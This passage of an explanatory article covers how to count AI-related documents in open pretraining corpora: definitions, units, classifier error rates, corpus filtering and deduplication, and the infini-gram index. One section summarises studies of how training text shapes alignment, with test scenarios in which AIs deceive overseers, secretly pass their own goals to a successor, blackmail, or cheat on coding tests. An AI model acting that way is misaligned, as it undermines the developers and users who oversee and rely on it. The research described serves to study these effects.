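# Counting AI-related documents in open pretraining datasets: search tools, keyword lists, classifiers and what the counts show

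## What is being counted, and why anyone wants the number

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers first train the model to do this on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that usually consists mostly of web pages. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using a far smaller collection of curated dialogues and pairs of better and worse answers. Many developers now add midtraining before post-training. Midtraining is a late stage of base-model training that uses a smaller and usually higher-quality data mixture (a list of sources and the weight each one gets).

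Companies that sell the leading models mostly keep their corpora secret, but other groups publish theirs. An open corpus is one whose full text anyone can download or search. Prominent examples are the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM. Each is a collection of records called documents. A document is usually a web page, but it can also be an article, a book or a file of computer code. Before training, software splits every document into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model handles as single units. A common English word is often one token, and a rare one may take three or four.

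Some documents in pretraining datasets are about AI itself. People want to count them mainly because they suspect that a model learns from such text how an AI behaves, and then behaves that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of this, training models from scratch on corpora with more or less text about AI. Their results leave plenty to argue about, including how much of this text an ordinary corpus contains to begin with. Answering that requires a definition of AI-related text, a unit to count, and some account of the counting tool's errors.

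### What makes a document AI-related

The loosest definition counts every document that mentions AI. A stricter one counts only documents that are mainly about AI. A third counts documents that depict what a real or fictional AI does, decides or tries to get. A document can meet the third definition without meeting the second, since a novel can portray a scheming computer at length and still be mainly about a marriage. Four test cases show where the definitions differ.

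| Document | Mentions AI | Is mainly about AI | Depicts how an AI behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advert that lists machine learning as a skill | Yes | No | No |
| Review of a Terminator film | Yes, perhaps without the words | No | Yes |
| Essay on AI risk | Yes | Yes | Depends on the essay |
| Repair manual for an electrical transformer | No | No | No |

The job advert is the easy case, and the web has many like it. A count under the first definition could be large and include a lot of text that contains no information about how an AI acts.

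The film review is harder to classify, because its subject is a film but any plot summary has to explain that a military computer system called Skynet turns on humanity. The reviewer may write "Skynet", "cyborg" and "the machines" without using the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a search for that phrase would miss a document that the third definition plainly covers. The essay depicts an AI's behaviour if it walks through a scenario in which a system deceives its overseers, but not if it only compares licensing schemes. People who label documents under the third definition therefore also need a rule for how much depiction is enough, whether a sentence, a paragraph or most of the text.

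The repair manual belongs to no category. It is included because "transformer" is also the name of the neural-network design behind most current language models, and a search for the word matches both uses. The keyword filter of Tice and colleagues flagged any document containing "transformer", even without a supporting term, so it would have removed the manual along with the machine-learning papers.

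The third definition looks like the right one for investigating the suspicion about behaviour, but it is the hardest to apply by machine because no fixed word identifies a depiction.

### Occurrences, documents and tokens

Once the category is defined, there are three ways to measure how much of it a corpus contains. The occurrence count is the number of times a string appears, including repeats within a document. The document count is the number of documents that contain the string or belong to the category. The token share is the fraction of the corpus's tokens that are in those documents.

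A hypothetical corpus has ten documents and 10,000 tokens. One document is a short fan page that repeats "Skynet" over and over, four are job adverts that each contain "machine learning" once, and one is a long essay that uses "superintelligence" occasionally. The other four have nothing to do with AI. No document contains more than one of the three terms.

| Term | Occurrence count | Document count | Tokens in those documents | Token share |
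|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Skynet" | 20 | 1 | 400 | 4% |
| "machine learning" | 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 10% |
| "superintelligence" | 9 | 1 | 6,000 | 60% |

Each term comes first on one measure, so accurate numbers could be used to show that the corpus is full of text about killer robots, recruiters or philosophy. Token share is the closest measure of what a model is exposed to in training, since training proceeds token by token, but it counts all of a long document toward the category even if only two lines are relevant.

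Published figures do not always have a clear unit. Tice and colleagues report that their filter flagged 9.30% of "pretraining data". Their list of training runs shows 453.5 billion unique tokens remaining out of 500 billion, which fits a token share of 9.3%. The same subtraction gives 6.8% for the midtraining data, but the reported figure is 7.88%, so its unit is less clear.

### Flagged documents and real ones

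No tool finds exactly the documents that belong to a category, so the share of documents a tool flags can be far from the true share, which is called the prevalence. Three rates describe the tool's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's documents that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of documents outside the category that the tool does not flag.

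Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 50 depict an AI's behaviour. A keyword search flags 90 documents, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 45/90, or 50%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%. It leaves 905 of the 950 other documents unflagged, so its specificity is about 95%. Despite the high recall and specificity, the flagged share is 9% while the prevalence is 5%, so reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would nearly double the answer.

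Precision falls as the category gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents belonged to it, the same recall and specificity would yield 9 correct flags and about 47 false ones, for a precision of 16%. A precision figure measured on one corpus therefore does not carry over to another with a different prevalence. Recall and specificity carry over somewhat better, provided the documents are of a similar kind. A formula can use those two rates to estimate the prevalence from the flagged share.

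The purpose determines which mistakes are tolerable. Tice and colleagues deliberately favoured recall over precision because they wanted a corpus with almost no text about AI left in it and could replace whatever they removed by mistake. That choice is sensible for filtering, but it makes their 9.30% a poor estimate of how much text about AI there was.

### Does text about AI shape how an AI behaves?

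The suspicion rests on the fact that a base model continues a text in whatever way its training made likely. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" sets up a character, and what that character is likely to do next depends on how the corpus portrays such characters. If most of the AIs in the corpus lie to their makers and resist being switched off, the likely continuation may be a lie. Tice and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, a phrase they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend. They try to shift the "alignment prior", the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it in a given role.

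They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on the ordinary text and a second on the text that remained after filtering. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of tokens, written by other language models to show AIs taking either the misaligned or the aligned course in a high-stakes situation.

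The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its successor and can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts on AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents use the scenarios from the article questions. No documents were written for the textbook questions, so those questions show whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Its last column gives the results on the article questions after identical post-training, with no system prompt.

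| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misalignment documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misalignment documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Alignment documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

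The first two rows are the most relevant to counting natural text, because only they differ in how much text written by people the model saw. Filtering lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set and 18 on the other. Each question had two options, and Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that guessed at random or always picked the first option would score 50%. They also found that the unfiltered model favoured one position more than their other models did. This bias was mild for most prompts and probably does not explain the whole gap between 45% and 31%, but part of the gap may reflect more haphazard answers rather than worse inclinations.

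The added misalignment documents had mixed effects. Spread through all of training, they raised misaligned choices by six points on the matched questions but had no effect on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour is easier to steer away from it. When the same kind of document appeared only in midtraining, about 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion, the rise was much larger, extended to the textbook questions and survived post-training. A count over an entire corpus does not capture this difference in when the documents appear.

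The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and the fall on the textbook questions rules out the possibility that the model simply memorised answers. Still, the two question sets share an author, a format and themes, and the synthetic documents were close to them in subject. When the same team tried gentler material, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion, the effect was far smaller. Each condition also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary by chance.

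*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested whether these findings hold for a larger model with modern training. OpenAI used a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned synthetic documents, a second on as many tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three copies then had reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not mask any effect of the documents.

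The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, with smaller gaps than in the original study, but not on the other tests. The versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same in five of seven chat evaluations. The misaligned version behaved better in a sixth, on difficult tradeoffs affecting human well-being, and the aligned version behaved better only in the seventh, a blackmail scenario. Both versions matched or beat the copy with no extra documents. On agentic tests, such as coding tasks that the model can pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI guesses that documents on this subject make alignment more salient to a model whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

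This is significant evidence against the idea that depictions of bad AIs in training data make models behave badly. But it doesn't quite test the filtering result, because OpenAI added synthetic text without removing any natural text.

Anthropic has reported better results with a different kind of document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution that describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, together with stories of AIs behaving well. A model's blackmail rate in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, though the training tasks were aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI had used mathematics and code. Kutasov and colleagues add that Claude "most likely" got its expectations of AIs from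 science fiction. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. They don't report how much science fiction the corpus contained, or how much of it portrays AIs as villains.

Later training can also undo such gains. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents discussing its own specification before alignment training, and found that this changed which values it learned from the same later examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) repeated the method and confirmed that it weakens the effect of later examples that contradict the specification. But misalignment rose with the share of contradicting examples, and one model was back at its baseline once they reached 20%.

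There is also a problem with the third definition, which may be too narrow. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) finetuned Qwen3-32B on documents about the *users* of AI. The tasks and settings were the same in every version, and only the users' predominant motive changed. After finetuning on documents in which people mostly use chatbots to exploit others, the model attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% for the other versions. The shift in beliefs about users persisted when Kumar and colleagues suppressed descriptions of what the assistant itself does, and documents about misaligned AIs did not reproduce the pattern. Finetuning a finished model is quite different from pretraining, but the results suggest that counting only depictions of AI behaviour would leave out other text that changes how a model acts.

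A count cannot settle this dispute. Even within a single study, the amount of text does not predict the size of the effect. Tice and colleagues moved the article score by 14 points when they removed some 50 billion tokens across pretraining and midtraining, and by 36 points when they added 5.5 billion tokens of alignment documents across the same two stages. But a count can show how much of this text the training data already contained, which affects how to interpret their results. The misalignment documents they added made up about 1% of training tokens. If depictions of misbehaving AIs already make up 5% of DCLM, that was an increase of about a fifth, and a six-point rise is a large effect for so small a change. If they make up 0.1%, the model saw about eleven times the usual amount and hardly changed.

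## Choosing a corpus: what the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM contain

The share of AI-related documents measured in DCLM may not hold for other open corpora, because they differ in their sources, cutoff dates and filtering. Most start with Common Crawl, though, a free archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Common Crawl publishes its pages in snapshots named by the year and week of the crawl, so 2023-06 is the crawl from around the start of February 2023.

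### Sources

Of the five corpora, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) depends least on Common Crawl, which supplies only 18% of its text. Another 14% is biomedical papers, 12% is a book collection called Books3, 10% is web pages that Reddit users linked to, and 9% is arXiv papers. The smaller of its 22 sources include film subtitles, philosophy papers and comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

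*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two very different datasets, RedPajama-V1 and RedPajama-V2. V1 is an attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, with seven sources and about 87% web text. V2 contains only web pages, from 84 snapshots. The team left them almost raw and attached quality scores so that users could do their own filtering.

Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), takes 81% of its tokens from web pages and the rest from code, Reddit, academic papers, old books and Wikipedia (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*). FineWeb and DCLM contain only web text. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, filtered from 96 snapshots (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). DCLM has two layers: DCLM-Pool, with 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text, and DCLM-Baseline, with the 3.8 trillion tokens kept after filtering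 (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *DataComp-LM*).

Ai2 released a newer corpus, Dolma 3, in 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and a smaller mix drawn from it to train the Olmo 3 models.

| Corpus | Size | Sources | Latest text | Language | Quality filter | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 825 GiB | 22, of which 18% Common Crawl | 2020 | Mostly English | Web pages similar to those Reddit users link to | Near-copies in the Common Crawl part |
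| RedPajama-V1 | 1.2T tokens | Seven, 87% web | April 2023 | Mostly English | Web pages similar to those Wikipedia cites | Within parts of each snapshot |
| RedPajama-V2 | 124T tokens, 113B documents | Web | April 2023 | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian | None, scores attached | Copies marked but left in |
| Dolma 1.6 | 3.1T tokens, 4.4B documents | Six, 81% web | March 2023 | English | Rules about form, toxicity classifier | Exact copies of addresses, documents and paragraphs |
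| FineWeb | 15T tokens | Web | Early 2024 | English | Rules about form | Near-copies within each snapshot |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8T tokens | Web | End of 2022 | English | Classifier keeps the top 10% | Near-copies |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9T tokens | 76% web, 14% academic PDFs, code, maths | December 2024 | English | Rules, then a classifier; best text repeated | Exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages |

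Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude got its expectations of AIs from science fiction, and testing that idea requires a corpus with modern novels. The Pile has many. Weber and colleagues removed Books3 from RedPajama-V1 because of copyright, which left only Project Gutenberg books from before 1919. Those books predate the word "robot", which Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced in 1920. Dolma's books also come from Project Gutenberg. Most of the fictional AIs in these two corpora would therefore have to come from web pages, such as reviews, plot summaries and fan sites.

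Corpora also differ in what counts as one document. Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways of dividing Reddit threads into documents and chose to make every post and comment its own document, because small models trained on that version scored better. Reddit therefore supplies 8.6% of Dolma's documents but only 2.9% of its tokens, while Dolma's 56,000 books average about 107,000 tokens each. Splitting threads also removes context. A long comment about how "it" would deceive its makers may well describe an AI, but a reader who sees only that comment cannot be sure.

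Except for RedPajama-V2, these corpora are almost entirely in English, so they contain very little evidence of how people write about AI in other languages. RedPajama-V2 has more than 8 trillion tokens in each of German, French and Spanish and nearly 5 trillion in Italian, but searching that text requires different terms. Germans write "KI" for AI, and "ai" is an everyday word in both French and Italian, so a case-insensitive search for it would match millions of irrelevant pages.

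### Dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two years after Gao and colleagues finished collecting the Pile. DCLM stops before 2023, so it contains at most a month of text from after the release. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on DCLM, so the natural text they used in pretraining came almost entirely from the web before ChatGPT. Their results may not predict well how the large volume of later writing about chatbots affects a model.

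RedPajama and Dolma add only a few months. FineWeb continues into early 2024, and Dolma 3 continues to the end of that year. None of the editions in the table has web pages from 2025 or 2026.

The parts of a single corpus can also have different end dates. Dolma 3's web pages and PDFs run to December 2024, but its arXiv collection stops in April 2023 and its Wikipedia text in March 2023. A yearly count of AI papers in the arXiv part would therefore fall to zero after 2023, even though the field was growing rapidly.

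### Quality filters

Developers judge their filters mainly by the benchmark scores of small models trained on the filtered text. The filters' effect on text about AI is incidental, and a researcher has to infer or measure it.

Dolma and FineWeb rely mostly on rules about the form of a text, which are not entirely neutral about subject matter. Dolma drops paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. If a job advert lists "machine learning" as a bullet point with no full stop, Dolma removes that line, and the advert may no longer mention AI. FineWeb drops a whole document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of them are shorter than 30 characters. These rules could remove an advert that consists mostly of bullet points.

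A classifier selects text by its resemblance to chosen examples. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained fastText, a simple and very fast program that scores a text by its words and word pairs, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of instructions and answers for training assistants, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half was a random sample of ordinary web text. Li and colleagues then kept the 10% of documents that scored highest.

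A page that answers "What is machine learning?" in a few friendly paragraphs should score well on this test. A press release for an AI product or a short story about a killer robot would probably score worse. Li and colleagues also tried Wikipedia as the example of good text, which would presumably have favoured encyclopedic accounts of AI, but they rejected it because the resulting model scored 35.7 on their main set of benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for the version they kept. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes another Ai2 model, attributes DCLM-Baseline's success partly to its makers having tuned it to tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

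FineWeb-Edu provides more direct evidence that a quality filter changes the subject matter. Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour very technical pages. They trained a classifier on most of the ratings and kept the documents it scored 3 or higher, which came to 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They sorted 50,000 documents from each corpus by topic and found that education and history made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, film and travel made up a smaller share.

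Film reviews and job adverts therefore probably make up less of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, and simple explanations of AI may make up more. That could raise the share of documents that are mainly about AI and lower the share that depict how an AI behaves. If so, reporting only one of those shares would misrepresent the filter's effect.

Dolma 3 also repeats the text its quality classifier scores highest, up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text include UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so pages that read like a chatbot's answers probably score well. Ettinger and colleagues used the scores to decide how much of each topic to discard and how much to repeat. They also gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than those topics have on the web.

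This can change a share considerably. Suppose documents about AI make up 1% of the 8.14 trillion web tokens in the Dolma 3 pool, or 81 billion tokens. If the training mix contains an average of 1.5 copies of each document, they contribute 122 billion of the mix's 4.51 trillion web tokens, and their share rises to 2.7%. The mix is therefore a better guide to what the model was trained on, though the pool better reflects what people wrote.

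The midtraining data for Olmo 3 needs a separate count, since Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AIs had a much larger effect when they appeared only in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the data's 100 billion tokens as synthetic. The data includes instruction data and step-by-step reasoning from other language models. AIs wrote much of this text and sometimes appear in it as speakers, even when the subject is unrelated to AI, such as algebra.

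### Deduplication

Dolma's deduplication removes identical copies of a document, and Soldaini and colleagues give the example of articles that appear in several online newspapers. If newspapers publish the same agency story about a chatbot, a copy survives this step when the newspaper has added its own header. A later step deletes repeated paragraphs, which may leave a page with little more than a headline.

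Penedo and colleagues used a more tolerant method called MinHash. It turns the overlapping five-word sequences in a document into 112 numbers, arranges the numbers in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if all the numbers in any one group match. Let *s* be the number of sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that either contains. The chance of a match is then

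1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which is about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and 5% when *s* is 0.5. A lightly edited agency story will usually count once under this method, and a thoroughly rewritten one will count as a new document.

These steps remove many documents. In Dolma, removing pages with the same address cut the number of web documents by 53%, and Dolma 3's full procedure cut it by 75%, from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The share of text about AI changes only if people copy that text more or less often than other text. Agency news and press releases are probably copied more than forum answers, so deduplication probably leaves a corpus with relatively more discussion of AI and less news about it. Whether this distorts a count depends on the question. If a model was trained on forty copies of a story, a count of the text it was trained on needs to include all forty.

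### Versions and sizes

Published sizes for the same corpus can differ. Li and colleagues put the Pile at 300 billion tokens, Penedo and colleagues at 340 billion, and Soldaini and colleagues at 387 billion. This is partly because the Pile repeats its better sources, with Wikipedia appearing three times. Gao and colleagues measured about 0.293 tokens per byte, or 260 billion tokens without the repeats and 395 billion with them. A different tokenizer would also give a different count for the same text.

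Reported token counts for RedPajama-V2 vary even more. Penedo and colleagues give 20 trillion, Li and colleagues 30 trillion, and Weber and colleagues more than 100 trillion. These figures probably cover different parts of the dataset. In Weber and colleagues' breakdown, the better-quality English text has 20.5 trillion tokens after deduplication, the same selection in all five languages has 30.4 trillion, and the whole dataset has 123.7 trillion. A researcher who counted flagged tokens in the English part and divided by the largest total would get a share about a sixth of the correct one.

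Token counts can change substantially between minor versions of a corpus. Web pages contributed about 2.5 trillion tokens to Dolma 1.6, but Penedo and colleagues put the web part of version 1.7 at 1.2 trillion. If 1% of the web tokens were about AI in both versions, the number of AI-related tokens would still fall from 25 billion to 12 billion. Document totals can also mislead. Ettinger and colleagues say that the document figures for their training mix refer to unique documents, yet they list 526 million code files in the mix and only 167 million in the pool. The larger figure apparently includes repeats.

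### Counting by crawl date

Counting each snapshot of a corpus separately shows changes over time that a single figure for the whole corpus would hide. Suppose that documents about AI make up 1% of the tokens in a corpus's snapshots up to 2022 and 5% in the later ones, and that the later ones hold a quarter of all its tokens. The overall share is 2%. Another corpus could also have an overall share of 2%, but with the same share in every snapshot. The first corpus would be a much better match for a model trained on recent web pages.

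Deduplication can distort such a count. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing copies across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards. This kept only the latest copy of each page that stayed online, so the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. In the 2013-48 snapshot, the procedure kept about 31 billion tokens and removed 460 billion. The remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, and a model trained on it did worse than one trained on the removed text. A time series from such a corpus would compare a small, low-quality part of the 2013 web with nearly all of the 2023 web.

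FineWeb is better suited to this because Penedo and colleagues removed copies only within each snapshot. Dolma 3 is less suitable because it keeps only the most recent copy of each group of near-identical pages. RedPajama-V2 works from the newest snapshot to the oldest when marking copies, but a researcher can ignore the marks and count every document.

FineWeb's total gives extra weight to pages that stay online for years. An essay on AI risk from 2008 that is still online can appear in dozens of snapshots. The crawl date also doesn't show when a page was written. Counts by snapshot show what was on the web at the time of each crawl, which is roughly what a developer could have collected then.

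The crawler may also visit a different mix of sites in each snapshot. A simple check is to count documents about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, in the same snapshots. If both counts jump in the same month, the crawl has probably changed.

The FineWeb team has also tracked phrases typical of chatbots across Common Crawl snapshots. These phrases are a rough sign that an AI wrote the text. Text written by AI, such as a chatbot's recipe for lentil soup, overlaps only partly with text about AI, such as a journalist's article on chatbots. After 2022, a rise in one could easily be mistaken for a rise in the other, so a researcher who wants to know what people write about AI should count them separately.

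### Which corpus for which question

The research question should determine which corpus to use first. The second corpus should differ from the first in as few ways as possible, so that any difference between the two results has a likely explanation.

| Question | First corpus | Second corpus | What a gap would mostly reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI text was on the web before ChatGPT? | A random sample of DCLM-Pool | FineWeb snapshots up to 2022 | Filtering and deduplication |
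| How has the amount changed since? | FineWeb, by snapshot | RedPajama-V2, by snapshot, up to April 2023 | Filtering and deduplication |
| What does an educational filter do to AI text? | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | The filter |
| How much AI text did a particular model train on? | Dolma 3 Mix, for Olmo 3 | The Dolma 3 pool | Selection, topic weights and repetition |
| How much fiction about AI is there? | The Pile | RedPajama-V1 | Modern books, but also later web pages |

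A comparison of two corpora should use the same definition, counting tool and unit for both, and should give the version of each corpus. The public search tools cover only some of these datasets, which limits the convenient choices.

Counting in two corpora guards against mistaking one team's decisions for a fact about the web, but only if the corpora have little data in common. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DCLM-Baseline supplies 3.71 trillion of the roughly 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens for Ai2's OLMo 2 models. A count in the OLMo 2 data is therefore bound to agree with one in DCLM-Baseline, and the agreement would not confirm either count. Corpora also share smaller sources. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 data back through Dolma to RedPajama, and Ettinger and colleagues used RedPajama's arXiv papers again in Dolma 3.

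## Counting exact phrases with infini-gram

DCLM-Baseline takes up 16.7 terabytes. A program reading through it at one gigabyte per second would take more than four and a half hours to count each phrase. An index avoids this because it is a data structure, built once from a corpus, that lets later searches look at only a tiny part of the text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe an index that can count phrases of any length in several open corpora, and they run a public service that lets anyone search it.

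### How a suffix array finds a phrase

infini-gram relies on a suffix array, which is easiest to follow on a very small corpus. Take a single document that consists of the six words "the AI said the AI is". A suffix is everything from one word to the end of the text, so there is one suffix for each word.

| Start position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 0 | the AI said the AI is |
| 1 | AI said the AI is |
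| 2 | said the AI is |
| 3 | the AI is |
| 4 | AI is |
| 5 | is |

The next step is to sort the suffixes alphabetically, ignoring case.

| Place in sorted order | Start position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | AI is |
| 1 | 1 | AI said the AI is |
| 2 | 5 | is |
| 3 | 2 | said the AI is |
| 4 | 3 | the AI is |
| 5 | 0 | the AI said the AI is |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, 0. The computer doesn't have to store the suffixes themselves, because it can read each one from the text, beginning at its start position.

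Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count "the AI", a program therefore only has to find where the block of suffixes beginning with those words starts and ends. It does this by binary search. It first looks near the middle, at place 3, and finds "said the AI is". That comes before "the AI" alphabetically, so the block must start after place 3. It then checks place 5 and place 4, and both suffixes begin with "the AI", so the block starts at place 4. A similar search shows that the block ends at place 5, so the phrase occurs twice.

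The array also gives the positions of the two matches, 3 and 0. Both are in the same document, so the occurrence count is 2 and the document count is 1.

The real index sorts tokens by ID number rather than words by spelling, which works equally well because the search needs only a consistent order. Searches are case-sensitive because "AI" and "ai" have different token IDs. A marker separates documents, and a list of their start positions is used to find which document contains a match.

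### Scaling up to trillions of tokens

Binary search stays fast on large corpora because each lookup in the array rules out half of the remaining positions. Finding the start of the block took three lookups in a six-word text. In RedPajama-V1, which has about 1.4 trillion tokens, it would take about 40, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion.

The index takes 7 bytes for each token of the corpus. Two bytes store the token, which is enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens, and the other five store one entry of the suffix array. For RedPajama-V1, the index takes about 10 terabytes, and Liu and colleagues built the array in about two days on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. A large corpus may not fit in memory during this step, so they split it into parts, each with its own suffix array. A search runs on all the parts at once and adds up the counts.

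A suffix array can count phrases of any length. In tests by Liu and colleagues on RedPajama, counting a phrase of 1,000 tokens took 19 milliseconds and counting one of two tokens took 20. Length makes little difference because most of the time is spent fetching data from the disk, and each fetch reads about 4,000 bytes of text whatever the phrase's length. By contrast, Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of every five-token phrase and its count would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of this size. The table would grow almost exponentially for longer phrases.

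### Using the public indexes

A program can query infini-gram through an API, an interface that accepts a short structured request and returns a structured answer. The manual, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, gives this request for counting a phrase in RedPajama-V1:

```
{"index": "v4_rpj_llama_s4", "query_type": "count",
 "query": "University of Washington"}
```

Leaving out a list of token numbers, the answer is:

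```
{"count": 2349754, "approx": false, "latency": 0.73,
 "tokens": ["▁University", "▁of", "▁Washington"]}
```

The phrase occurs exactly 2,349,754 times, and the search took 0.73 milliseconds. The last field shows how the tokenizer split the query, where an underscore marks the space before a word. A researcher can count a phrase about AI by changing the query text, and search a different corpus by changing the index name. The manual lists 13 indexes.

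| Corpus | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data of three finished assistants: OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE (one index each) | 3.16 billion each | 4.61 trillion each |
| OLMo-mix-1124, the pretraining data of OLMo 2 | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.95 billion | 4.34 trillion |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion |
| RedPajama-V1 | 931 million | 1.39 trillion |
| The Pile, training set | 211 million | 383 billion |
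| C4, an older web corpus | 365 million | 198 billion |
| A sample of Dolma 1.6 (two indexes) | 13 million | 9.2 or 8.0 billion |
| The Pile, validation set (two indexes) | 214,670 | 394 or 383 million |

Infini-gram has no index of FineWeb, RedPajama-V2 or Dolma 3, so it cannot be used to measure how the use of a phrase changed after ChatGPT. It has two indexes of the same Dolma sample, one built with Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer and the other with OLMo's. The Llama 2 tokenizer produces 14% more tokens, which makes any rate per billion tokens about 12% lower. The choice of tokenizer is probably also one reason why DCLM-Baseline has 4.34 trillion tokens in infini-gram, while Li and colleagues counted 3.8 trillion.

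The indexes for the finished assistants are about 35 billion tokens larger than the one for OLMo 2's pretraining data, presumably because they include midtraining and post-training text. Liu and colleagues point out that when one index covers a corpus and another covers part of it, subtracting the counts gives the count for the rest. If the larger indexes contain all the pretraining data, a researcher could use this method to estimate how often a phrase appears in the data from the later stages.

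The list of indexes also changes. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG*, the service added Dolma 1.7 in June 2024 and planned to retire the full Dolma 1.6 index nine days later. Published counts should therefore include the index name and search date.

#### Combining phrases

The API also accepts several phrases joined by AND and OR. OR takes precedence over AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so the query `Skynet OR HAL 9000 AND artificial intelligence` finds places where "artificial intelligence" appears near either "Skynet" or "HAL 9000". By default, "near" means at most 100 tokens apart, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. A film review that names Skynet at the start and mentions artificial intelligence only in its last paragraph may not match.

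Counts of a single phrase are exact. The count for an AND query is approximate, and is marked `"approx": true`, when one of the query's parts has more than 50,000 matches. The service then checks a random 50,000 of them and estimates the total. This estimate can be far off if the combination is rare. Suppose "artificial intelligence" has 5 million matches, of which 100 are near the word "Skynet". A sample of 50,000 would include one of those 100 on average, and none about 37% of the time. According to infini-gram's manual, even a query as simple as `birds AND oil` may return zero for this reason. Raising the sample limit to its maximum of 500,000 would turn up about ten of the 100 matches, so the estimate would still be rough.

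#### Reading the matches

Retrieving documents takes two requests. `find` returns the range of positions that the phrase occupies in the suffix array of each part of the corpus. `get_doc_by_rank` then returns up to 10,000 tokens of the document for any one of those positions. Reading a few dozen of these documents is a quick way to check whether a phrase means what the researcher assumed.

A researcher who samples matches should pick them at random, because infini-gram keeps suffixes in sorted order and neighbouring matches continue with the same or similar tokens after the phrase. The first hundred matches for "the AI", for example, might all continue with the same word. One advantage of the sorting is that copies of the same passage end up side by side and are easy to notice.

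### How a count can mislead

infini-gram counts occurrences, but a researcher can work out a document count from its matches. Each retrieved document comes with a number that identifies it. For a phrase with a few hundred matches, a script can retrieve them all and count the different document numbers. For a common phrase, a random sample of matches is enough:

documents ≈ occurrences × average of 1/*k*

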